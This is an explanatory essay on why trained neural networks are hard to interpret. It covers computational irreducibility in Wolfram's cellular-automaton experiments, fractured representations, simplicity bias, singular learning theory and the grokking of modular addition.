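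Wolfram then replaced the two rules with simpler ones that look at only two cells, AND (black if both are black) and XOR (black if exactly one is black). In one run aimed at a pattern that lasts 30 steps, he tried 1,705 mutations and discarded 925. Another target was a step function, which jumps between fixed values. The position of a black cell in the first row stood for the input x, and its position in the last row stood for the output. After 50,000 mutations the array came close to the right answers, again in a way he could trace but not explain.

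He also tried every possible first row on the trained array, including rows with several black cells, which were not used in training. The last row was most often entirely white, and the next most common results were the two correct values of the function. Slightly different first rows could lead to different results, and he found no simple way to describe which first rows lead to which results.

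The readable solution isn't always the smallest. For the one-step function of Rule 30, Wolfram wrote out a formula in AND and XOR and laid it out as an array that is easy to follow. It was considerably larger than the smallest arrays that compute the same function, and larger than those that mutation had found, but these smaller arrays look random.

### The trade-off

Wolfram concludes that training does not build mechanisms. He compares it to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around instead of bricks made to fit. The only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is that those stones were available. He thinks irreducibility is also why training succeeds at all, because complicated behaviour is so varied that a search that gets stuck nearly always has some way out.

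This creates a trade-off, because a system must be computationally reducible for people to know in advance what it will do, but a system that makes the richest use of computation will be capable of irreducible behaviour. Wolfram accepts that there might have been reducible ways to do everything people want from machine learning, but he takes his experiments as evidence that training does not find them, even for very simple problems. He reissued the essay as an e-book in October 2025 with the same section headings and conclusion.

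Wolfram acknowledges that every irreducible system has pockets of reducibility, aspects that people can predict with limited work, and that physical laws describe such pockets. Large networks presumably have them too, since their training curves are often smooth. But he doubts whether these pockets concern anything people want to know. A brain's electrical rhythms, for example, are regular but may reveal little about what the brain is working out.

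The other qualification is that machine learning does poorly when the task itself is irreducible. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram tested this on a cellular automaton with both simple and complicated behaviour. He trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 weights on 32 million examples to continue a picture of the automaton's behaviour from its top half. The network was right where the behaviour was simple and only vaguely right elsewhere, and once a prediction went slightly wrong, the rest got worse.

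His explanation is that for most tasks where machine learning succeeds, many programs do more or less the right thing, and training only has to find one. This weakens his main conclusion more than he acknowledges. If many programs would work, the output can't depend much on the details of any one, and a description that leaves out those details may still be approximately right. But it may be right only on ordinary inputs. The arrays that learned the step function agree on their training inputs, and there is no reason to expect them to agree on unusual ones.

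### Does a trained array have a shortcut?

Wolfram judged the arrays by their appearance. He writes that training ends up using what "we can expect" to be irreducible processes, but he did not test this expectation. Appearance is a poor guide to irreducibility, since Rule 146 looks random yet has a summary that follows one of the simplest rules.

A test would need a definition of "less work". One could train arrays of increasing size on the same kind of task, look for a method that finds the last row without filling in every cell, and check whether the saving grows with the size of the array. For some of Wolfram's targets the question hardly makes sense. The 50-step pattern has one starting row and one lifetime, so anyone can answer 50 without running it. The function computed by the Rule 30 array has eight possible inputs, so an eight-line table describes it completely. Both behaviours are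 trivial to state, even though the mechanisms are obscure. The step-function array is a better candidate for irreducibility, but only on first rows it was not trained on.

The training method also matters. The program scores only the final result, so a tidy array has no advantage over an untidy one, and there are presumably far more untidy ones. Wolfram also tried a method that tests every possible mutation and makes whichever one helps most. For a lifetime target, starting from an array with the same rule everywhere, this method found a solution he calls "very 'mechanical'". For the step function, it got stuck.

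That method is the closest thing in his experiments on arrays to gradient descent, the standard way to train a network. Gradient descent calculates, for all the weights at once, how a small change in each would affect the error, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Separate evidence suggests that gradient descent favours simple functions, a preference that random mutation may not share. Wolfram trained a few small networks of about 100 weights by gradient descent and found their inner workings just as hard to interpret, but he again judged this from plots. Networks that small may also be a poor guide to networks with trillions of weights.

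### The argument from efficiency

Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) reach Wolfram's conclusion through a different argument, without experiments. Their paper, *The Dragon Hatchling*, presents a brain-inspired language model, and an appendix lists properties they expect any efficient system of this sort to have. One of them, "No Easy Simulation", is that nobody can predict or approximate the system's results with less computation than it takes to run it.

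Their reasoning starts from a physical system that solves some problem. Electric current flowing through a network of resistors, for example, settles into a pattern that solves a set of equations. Finding that pattern with Ohm's law takes far less work than tracking electrons. Kosowski and colleagues argue that a system that has learned to solve the problem will have found the easier method too, since learners tend to settle on whatever takes the least effort. After learning, the system uses every available shortcut, so an observer has none left to find. They present this as a hypothesis, not a theorem.

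The weak point is the assumption about effort. Training rewards a network for lower error, and engineers usually fix the amount of arithmetic in a forward pass before training starts. A network with 100 layers will use all 100 to decide whether a number is even. There is some indirect pressure to compute efficiently, because many abilities have to share the same weights, but networks evidently still do much more computation than they need to. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, took a small network that gradient descent had trained to draw a picture. They removed one of each pair of neurons that responded almost identically, retrained the rest and repeated the process. This cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343, so training alone had not found a method that needed only about a sixteenth of the weights.

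The argument also depends on the observer wanting everything the system produces. A perfectly efficient process can still be easy to predict in the respects that matter to somebody. For example, mathematicians have proved that any method that sorts a million names by comparing them in pairs needs about 18.5 million comparisons for some starting orders. Good methods come close to that, so there is no shortcut to the sorted list. But finding out which name will come first takes only 999,999 comparisons, and knowing that the list will be in alphabetical order takes none.

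Kosowski and colleagues seem to agree in practice. They designed their model to be interpretable. Only about 5 per cent of its neurons are active at a time, and they found individual connections that strengthen whenever the text concerns a particular concept. They also hope for a theory that would use short tests to put statistical bounds on how large models behave over long periods. Such a theory would let people predict a good deal about a system, though they would still have to run it to learn its exact output.

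The argument is partly right. Companies spend heavily on making their largest networks cheap to run, so an outsider is unlikely to find a way to reproduce all of such a network's outputs for a hundredth of the cost.

### Two ways to draw a skull

Wolfram's arrays don't show whether gradient descent also produces needlessly complicated mechanisms. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares a network trained by gradient descent with a tidier network that does the same thing.

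The tidier networks come from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and picked the ones they liked, and the site produced variations of those for the next round. A small neural network generated each image by taking the position of a pixel and returning its colour, so the image showed the network's response to every possible input. One can also draw each neuron as a picture of how strongly it responds at every position.

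Kumar and colleagues took three Picbreeder networks, which generate images of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They rewrote each network in standard layers without changing what it computes, then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the image. After 100,000 steps, the trained networks' images looked the same as the originals.

The networks' neurons differ. In the Picbreeder skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The network has only 24 distinct neuron patterns. In the trained copy, the two halves of the skull do not match in any of the 12 layers before the output, and the neurons show fine, irregular detail that cancels out in the output. The network trained to draw the butterfly has separate machinery for each wing, and the one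 trained to draw the apple mixes up the fruit with its stem.

Changing one weight at a time made the difference even clearer. In the Picbreeder networks, some changes opened the skull's mouth, made it wink, or swung the apple's stem from side to side, whereas changes to the trained copies mostly produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues say the copies have a "fractured entangled representation", in which one regularity, such as symmetry, is stored in several unconnected pieces (fractured) and features that ought to be independent affect one another (entangled). They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce such representations in large models as well.

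One possible objection is that the copies are orderly in a different coordinate system, where each feature is a combination of neurons. Kumar and colleagues looked for such combinations with one standard method, principal component analysis, and the patterns became only slightly more orderly. They also changed the weights along random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of coordinates. The trained network's skull still fell apart, while the Picbreeder one changed smoothly.

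Fracture makes a network's description longer, though, and is not evidence of irreducibility. A fractured network stores the same information more than once, so its description is longer than it needs to be. The Picbreeder network produces the same outputs much more simply, so it provides a short explanation of *what* the trained copy computes. That explanation is wrong about *how* the copy computes it, and a correct account of the mechanism may be long and messy. This is mainly a problem for mechanistic interpretability, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that it may partly explain why the field finds large models so hard to understand.

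Two networks with the same outputs can respond differently to further training if they compute those outputs differently. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the function |x| as an example. A network built by hand can compute it with one weight that sets the slope on both sides of zero. If further training on positive numbers makes the slope steeper, the same weight steepens the other side. A network trained from scratch usually has no such weight, and the side that gets no further training is likely to go wrong. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks on part of their input range towards a changed pattern and back. The networks with a tidier internal organisation kept the rest of the pattern much better, as long as each change was small and fitted that organisation. A perfect description of a network's present behaviour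 may therefore not be enough to predict how more training will change it.

Gradient descent may not be to blame. Kumar and colleagues point to a 2011 experiment in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used Picbreeder's own evolutionary method to aim directly at Picbreeder images. The resulting networks were more bloated than the originals, whose breeders had mostly not been aiming for those images. Symmetry had appeared early in the skull's ancestry, long before anything like a skull, and later changes built on it. Nothing makes a search aimed directly at a fixed target find symmetry first, which may also be true of Wolfram's mutations.

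The mess is also partly avoidable. Pruning made the neurons in the network that Do and colleagues studied visibly more regular, and the choice of which connections to keep mattered more than the number kept. When they pruned to the same size with three other methods, changing any single weight made the picture unrecognisable to the AI model that judged it. The number of layers also mattered, and the best number differed for each picture. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a penalty during training. A second network compresses the first network's activity into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them, and the first is penalised when the reconstruction is far off. Some of the butterfly networks trained this way had much more symmetrical neurons, though the results varied with the random starting weights and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly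 less well.

The penalty also helped a small network built like a language model learn division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic with remainders. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. With the best version of the penalty, it typically solved the other half after 8,000 steps, compared with 98,000 without the penalty. In this case, the more orderly network also learned the general rule sooner.

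All of this evidence comes from small networks, most of which learned a single image. A language model is trained on examples of a regularity like addition in an enormous number of settings, which might push it towards a single mechanism. Kumar and colleagues give an ambiguous example. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but made the total 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 gets both right, but we can't tell from its answers alone whether it acquired one general way of adding or has separate ways that now all work.

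### Serial work in one forward pass

Irreducibility usually comes from long chains of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. A single forward pass can't contain a very long chain, because most of its multiplications happen in parallel and its longest chain has about as many steps as the network has layers, typically dozens to a few hundred.

A neural network layer can apply one step of Rule 30 with four neurons per cell, one for each combination of cells that makes the new cell black. A hundred layers can then run the rule for 100 steps. A wider layer can take k steps at once by storing a bigger table. A cell's colour k steps later depends on 2k + 1 cells, and half of their combinations make it black, so the layer needs 4ᵏ neurons per cell. To run 1,000 steps in 100 layers, each layer must take ten steps, which requires about a million neurons per cell. Running 2,000 steps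 in the same 100 layers requires about a trillion. A cleverer method might need fewer neurons, but this one soon becomes impractical.

A more general result applies to transformers, the standard design for language models, which use the same layers for inputs of any length. With enough processors, each layer runs quickly even on a long input, because its sums can be computed in parallel. Adding a thousand numbers in pairs, for example, takes ten rounds. A single pass is therefore a fast parallel method, as long as the network stores its numbers with limited precision. Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, so unless every problem in P has a fast parallel method, no transformer can predict Rule 110 in a single pass for every starting row and for as many steps as the row has cells.

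A language model gets around this by writing. Each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can use up to 100,000 layers in sequence. It could run Rule 30 for 2,000 steps by writing out every hundredth row and continuing from there. Kosowski and colleagues note that a transformer that writes out its reasoning can in principle carry out any computation. But they also estimate that simulating a single step of reasoning in a human brain by generic methods would take billions of tokens, so this ability may have little practical use.

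A standard transformer can get round the limit only by writing tokens. Later passes can also look up internal values from earlier ones, but those values feed only into higher layers, so a chain that never goes through a written token still ends at the top layer. The intermediate results of a very long calculation must therefore pass through the written tokens, where an observer can look for them, although the model need not write them in a form that people can read. With a vocabulary of 100,000, each token carries at most about 17 bits. Recurrent networks, in which a layer's state feeds back into the same layer at the next token, can carry a long chain forward without writing any of it down.

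## Why training favours simple functions

The trained network that Kumar and colleagues examined produced a simple image of a skull, but its internal computation was messy. Simplicity bias concerns the function from inputs to outputs, not how the network computes it. If training tends to find functions with short descriptions, people may be able to state briefly what a capable network does even when they cannot follow its arithmetic. The first evidence for this bias comes from counting how many weight settings produce each function.

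### From weights to functions

A network can compute the same function with many different settings of its weights. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged. If a neuron outputs max(0, total), where the total is the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias, doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged. If that total is negative for every input, the neuron always outputs 0, so its outgoing weights can take any values. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, use the term parameter-function map for the rule that takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes. P(f) is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f.

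A single neuron shows how uneven P(f) can be. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₀ is above zero. There are 16 yes-or-no functions of two such inputs, so each would have a probability of 6.25 per cent if all were equally likely. If all three weights are drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero, the neuron outputs no for every input 27.7 per cent of the time, and yes for every input equally often. It computes AND (yes only if both inputs are 1) 1.5 per cent of the time. It never computes XOR, which takes more than one neuron.

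### The bound on P(f)

For larger networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the probability of a function falls exponentially with its complexity:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b)

Here K̃(f) is a computable stand-in for the Kolmogorov complexity K(f), and the constants a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the largest probability a function can have.

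The bound comes from Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, who derived it for input–output maps in general and write the last term as −b. They tested it on the folding of RNA molecules, a model of the body clock and a model of financial trading, among others. Applied to networks, the argument has three steps:

1. Computers store weights with limited precision, so a network has a finite number of settings. A short program can go through all of them, work out which function each one computes, and list every function with its probability.
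2. A standard code gives each function on the list a label, with shorter labels for more probable functions. The label of f takes about log₂(1/P(f)) + 1 bits.
3. The program and the label together describe f. So K(f) is at most log₂(1/P(f)) plus a constant, and therefore P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + constant).

For example, a function that one random network in a million computes has a label of about 21 bits. The constant covers the program, which includes a description of the architecture, so the argument works only when the architecture is much simpler than the function. Dingle and colleagues give a counterexample, a map that multiplies 32 input bits by a fixed table of 1,024 random signs and keeps only the sign of each total. Some of its outputs are far more probable than others, but the probable ones are no simpler, because the table holds far more information than any 32-bit output.

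Since K is uncomputable, Dingle and colleagues replace it with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression. They represent a yes-or-no function as a string of n bits, which are its answers to all possible inputs in order. The algorithm cuts the string from left to right into words, each the shortest piece that has not appeared before. K̃ is log₂ n times the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. The 128-bit string 010101… splits into three words (0, then 1, then all the rest), so its K̃ is 7 × 3 = 21. A string of 128 coin flips splits into about twenty words. Strings of all zeros or all ones are assigned log₂ n, which is 7 here.

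The constant a corrects the scale of K̃. It is roughly log₂ of the number of possible outputs, divided by the largest value K̃ can take. The default value for b is zero, and a small sample usually gives a more precise estimate. With K̃ in place of K, the bound is an approximate rule that researchers have to test on each kind of map. The bound is also only an upper limit, so some simple functions may be rare too.

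### Random networks with seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues chose a small network so they could count how often it computed each function. It takes seven inputs of 0 or 1, passes them through two layers of 40 neurons, and outputs 0 or 1. The seven inputs have 128 combinations, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The network can compute almost all of them. The researchers drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and recorded which function each one produced.

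The counts from the ten billion draws closely followed Zipf's law, under which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. The most common function accounts for about one random network in 89, and the millionth for about one in 89 million. If every function were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. All the common functions had low K̃. Functions that were simpler by other measures, such as the size of their shortest logical formula, also tended to be more probable.

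Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude. Most of this range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws cannot measure probabilities much below one in ten billion. Zipf's law also implies that random networks often compute fairly complex functions. Under it, half of them compute a function outside the 2⁶⁴ most common.

For larger networks, the researchers could only estimate probabilities. They estimated how likely a random network was to give all of 10,000 images their assigned labels. This probability fell by many orders of magnitude as they replaced more of the labels with random ones.

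### Weakening the bias

These results show that random networks tend to compute simple functions, but not that this bias is why trained networks generalise (give right answers on inputs outside their training set). Testing that requires changing the bias while keeping everything else the same. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, did this with seven-input networks whose neurons use tanh, an S-shaped function, in place of max(0, total). The strength of the bias in these networks depends on how widely the random starting weights are spread. With a standard deviation of 1, the bias resembles the one Valle Pérez and colleagues found, and with a standard deviation of 8, it is weaker.

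The researchers trained strongly and weakly biased ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training inputs perfectly, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the rest. The weakly biased networks made many more errors than the strongly biased ones on simple target functions. Both did badly on very complex targets. Across 1,000 runs from different starting weights, strongly biased networks usually found functions simpler than the target, and weakly biased ones found functions more complex than the target.

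Even the weaker bias, at a standard deviation of 8, makes the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. But there are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity K, so complex functions together have most of the probability unless P(f) falls about as fast as 2⁻ᴷ. At a standard deviation of 1 it does, and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If P(f) fell slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 110 would together be about 1,000 times as probable as those of complexity 10.

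Training examples then narrow the choice of function. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, so one that is wrong on a tenth of inputs fits 64 examples about 0.1 per cent of the time. For each level of complexity, Mingard and colleagues multiplied this probability by the probability that a random network computes a function of that complexity. The result closely predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be, for several targets and training set sizes.

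They also tried discarding every function above a chosen complexity. For a learner with no bias towards simple functions, the error grew steadily as they raised this limit beyond the complexity of the target. For the strongly biased network, the error barely changed, because such a network seldom learns a complex function even when it could. Networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs showed the same pattern, generalising worse when their starting weights were more widely spread.

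Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why networks generalise at all. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from further biases that the training method adds.

### Architecture, starting weights, training method and weight decay

Random networks are untrained, so any bias they show comes from the architecture and the way their weights are drawn. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared random networks of many architectures in *Neural Redshift*. They gave each network a grid of points, drew its outputs as a greyscale image, and measured how fine-grained and compressible the image was. ReLU networks, whose neurons output max(0, total), almost always produced smooth, simple images, however many layers they had and however large their weights. Networks with tanh or sine neurons produced complex images when they had large weights or many layers.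 Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each layer, and residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass it, lowered complexity. Multiplying internal values together, as the attention layers of language models do, raised it. The number of neurons per layer had no effect.

The same tendency appears in the GPT-2 language model before training. Teney and colleagues gave it random weights and one random token, then had it generate 100 more. Over 1,000 sequences, the text was quite compressible on average, and how compressible it was depended on the type of neuron.

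The starting weights matter in tanh networks, as Mingard and colleagues showed experimentally, but hardly at all in ReLU networks. Teney and colleagues trained an architecture biased towards simple functions, starting from weights that computed a complex one. Training did not end at a complex function, so the starting weights did not determine the outcome.

Researchers disagree more about how much the training method adds. Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights using a small batch of examples at a time. The volume hypothesis holds that SGD is a minor factor. On this view, among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill much more of the space than those that don't, so almost any method of finding a fit would land on one that generalises well. Researchers can test this by drawing random weights until a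 network fits the data, then comparing that network with a trained one.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested the hypothesis on networks with about 76,000 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1. Sampling networks at random until one fit 600 images would take impossibly long, so they used a method from statistical physics. A random walk flips a few weights at a time, and each visit to a level of accuracy increases the penalty for returning to it. Once the walk visits all levels equally often, the number of networks at each level can be calculated from the penalties. Some of these calculations took more than three weeks.

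| Training images (handwritten digits) | Test accuracy of a typical random network that fits them | Test accuracy after gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy, so the architecture and the data account for most of the accuracy at 600 images, and gradient descent adds 13.5 points. This gain shrank with more data in most of the cases Pakman and colleagues studied, but for one deeper network it grew from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. Networks with ordinary weights might behave differently.

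Other studies also find that both SGD and the architecture play a role. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), widening the layers improved networks trained by SGD but left randomly sampled ones mostly unaffected, so that benefit comes from SGD. Extra depth harmed both kinds, which suggests that the architecture is responsible. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that, for a simplified kind of network, random sampling fails to generalise when the network is wide relative to its depth but succeeds when it is deep relative to its width.

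Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, seems to be optional. Valle Pérez and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which networks generalised well without it. Measurements by Teney and colleagues suggest that it would push tanh-like networks towards simpler functions but make little difference to ReLU networks. Engineers can also encourage simplicity more directly. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use polynomials to approximate a network's outputs along paths between data points, and penalise high degrees. The penalty improved generalisation on image and text classification and in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards.

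### Singular learning theory

The bound on P(f) covers whole functions, which one can count only in tiny networks. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, instead measures the region of weight space around one trained solution. It describes Bayesian learning, in which every setting of the weights has a probability and each new example shifts probability towards the settings that fit it. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its total weight after n examples, so the lower a region's free energy, the more probable it is. It is approximately

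F ≈ n·L + λ·log n

where L is the average loss (error) per example at the best point of the region, and λ is the local learning coefficient.

The second term comes from the volume of settings whose loss is close to the best. Over n examples, settings whose loss exceeds the best by much more than 1/n lose most of their probability, so only those within about 1/n of the best still matter. In general, the volume of settings within ε of the best loss shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. With ε = 1/n, the volume is about n^(−λ), so its negative logarithm is about λ·log n.

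If a network has one weight w and its loss is w², the loss stays within ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. The width of this range is proportional to ε^½, so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the width is proportional to ε^¼, so λ is only ¼, because w can be set less precisely. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. If a network has d weights and its loss rises quadratically in every direction from the minimum, λ is d/2. Redundancy among the weights lowers λ, so one can think of 2λ as an effective number of weights.

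This also makes λ a description length. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) consider a sender who transmits n data points by sending a model, then the data encoded using that model. They prove that some such code has an average length only about λ·log n above the shortest possible. With λ = 10 and a million data points, the extra length is about 200 bits. In this code, models that fill more of the weight space get shorter labels.

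The formula predicts when learning will move from a simple solution to a complex one. Suppose the complex solution's loss is 0.01 lower per example and its λ is 20 higher. The two solutions have equal free energy when n/log n = 20/0.01 = 2,000, which is at about 19,800 examples using natural logarithms. The simple solution is more probable before that point, and the complex one is more probable after it.

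### Language models and reinforcement learning

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model, so researchers estimate it. Urdshals and colleagues compared these estimates with how much a model can be compressed before its loss rises by a set amount. They tested open language models from the Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion weights. Models with higher estimates were generally less compressible, which gives some independent support for using the estimates at this scale.

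The order in which language models learn also fits a bias towards simplicity. *Position* (2026), which calls for more study of how training unfolds, reviews evidence that these models first learn how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which, and learn more complicated patterns later. It also suggests that training may instead favour patterns that occur often, and that the frequent patterns in text may happen to be simple.

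Learning an easy pattern can also delay learning a harder one. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes how a language model can lower its loss on a text by predicting it from a familiar phrase, before it has learned the reasoning in the text. The paper proposes training a small model briefly, finding the examples on which that model's loss stays high, and including more of them in the training data.

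In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend the free energy formula to agents by replacing L with regret, the difference between the reward a policy earns on average and the most it could earn. They then trained a 15-layer network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In about a third of the games the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere.

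The policy developed in three stages. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Next it went to the top-left region by a fixed route that passed through the cheese if possible. Finally it went straight to the cheese. At each transition the regret dropped sharply and the estimate of λ rose, as the theory predicts. During the last stage the estimate slowly fell although the policy hardly changed, so training apparently continued to simplify how the network stored the same behaviour.

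This is one small game, and the theory describes Bayesian learning. Elliott and colleagues say its exact relation to gradient descent is still an open problem.

The late fall in λ is notable because the volume argument gives little reason to expect tidy mechanisms. A simple function is probable because a great many weight settings compute it, and presumably an engineer would choose few of them. Wolfram's trained arrays and the fractured skull network are what one would expect from picking among so many varied settings.

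### Simple by which measure

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of language, and a neural network's architecture acts as its language, so a function that is simple for people may be complex for a network. Teney and colleagues trained networks to add several whole numbers between 0 and 15 and decide whether the remainder, after dividing the total by M, was at most M/2. A one-line program can do this for any M. But the smaller M is, the more often the answer switches between yes and no as the total grows. A ReLU network learned the rule for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 it fitted the training examples perfectly and failed on new ones. Some networks with other types of neuron learned all three versions after the researchers tuned a scaling factor.

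Networks can also be biased towards functions that are too simple. In another experiment, Teney and colleagues placed a coloured band beside each image of a handwritten digit, so that either the colour or the digit gave the right answer. Architectures with a strong bias towards low complexity relied on the colour. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports a similar result for parity, which is whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. Transformers are so strongly biased towards simplicity that they fail to learn from some specially constructed data sets when some of the labels are wrong.

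In a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for the best type of neuron for each task. For image tasks, the search found almost exactly the standard types. For several other tasks, it found neurons that favour more complex functions and perform better. But removing the bias altogether does not help. Gradient descent could train an architecture that Teney and colleagues designed in 2024 to treat all frequencies equally, but the architecture was practically useless.

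This means that a function favoured by training has a short description in the language of that architecture. People may find that description hard to read, and the function need not have a short one in words.

### Data that demand complexity

The bias towards simplicity selects among functions that fit the data, and if the data are complicated, the simplest function that fits them is complicated too. Networks can memorise photographs with randomly assigned labels, and this takes them little longer than learning the true labels.

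Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a two-part compression problem, as Urdshals and colleagues do. A more complex feature is worth learning once it saves more bits on the data than are needed to describe it. They predicted that networks would start with simple shortcuts and move to complex features as the amount of data grew. On a partly artificial benchmark, the networks followed the same sequence of solutions as an ideal compressor.

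Language models train on so much text that even a tiny improvement in loss can outweigh a large increase in complexity. For ten trillion tokens, log n is about 30. A feature that lowers the average loss by one billionth per token lowers the total loss by 10,000, so the free energy formula favours it even if it raises λ by 300. The formula is only a rough guide to gradient descent, but it suggests that a large model will learn a huge number of rarely useful facts and rules. Each may have a short description, but a complete list could still be very long.

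### Short descriptions that are slow to run

All these measures concern length, and none of them limits running time. The description used in the proof of the bound on P(f), for example, would take extremely long to run, because it goes through every possible setting of the weights.

The same is true of λ. If a network that runs Rule 30 one step per layer uses the same weights for every cell and step, about 20 numbers specify it, so λ is at most about 10 however many steps the network runs.

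Gradient descent might never find such a network, since Wolfram failed to train one to compute Rule 30's centre column. The compression measure in the experiments also rates functions of this kind as complex. Dingle and colleagues exclude maps that produce many pseudorandom outputs, because a string like the digits of π has a short program but the Lempel-Ziv method rates it as incompressible. Ordinary training may therefore tend to avoid functions whose outputs look random, which would make irreducible behaviour less likely within a single forward pass.

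However, repeating a simple function can also produce irreducible behaviour, as apparently happens with Rule 30. A language model repeats its function in this way when it reads its own output, as does an agent when it acts on a world that its last action changed. Training can therefore favour a simple function for each pass and still produce a model whose long runs nobody can predict without carrying them out.

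## How much of a trained network has been explained

Simplicity bias makes a trained network likely to compute a function with a short description, but researchers still have to find that description and work out how the network produces its outputs. They have come closest to doing both in tiny networks that do arithmetic.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the algorithm inside a small transformer they had trained on addition modulo 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37.

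The network represents each number as a point on a circle and adds by rotating around it. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes the steps. Let w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency.

1. The first weights turn the number a into the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), which is a point on a circle. They do the same for b.
2. The middle of the network combines the two points into the point for the sum, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
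3. For each possible answer c, the last weights compute cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)). This score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.

The remainder needs no separate step, because a full turn ends where it began. With k = 1, the number 100 is 100/113 of a turn, and 50 adds another 50/113. The total is one full turn plus 37/113 of a turn, which is the point for 37.

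With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one; 38, for instance, scores 0.998 at k = 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies. At k = 30, the same answer scores −0.10, so its combined score for the two frequencies is well below the correct answer's. Nanda and colleagues checked their account by examining the network's weights and internal activity, and by removing parts of the computation one frequency at a time.

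Networks trained on this task often learn the training examples perfectly but fail on all other pairs, then suddenly get those right much later. Researchers call this grokking. Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to measure how much of the rotation algorithm was present at each point in training, and found three phases. The network first memorises the training pairs, then the rotation algorithm grows smoothly alongside the memorised answers, and finally the memorised answers disappear. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the sudden improvement comes in this last phase because the memorised part had been adding noise that spoiled the rotation algorithm's answers. Weight decay removes the memorised part because it is more complex than the rotation algorithm.

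One addition and at most one subtraction are enough to predict this network's answer, which is far less arithmetic than its forward pass uses. But the researchers chose a task whose answer they already knew, so the result provides little evidence about networks whose function nobody can write down.

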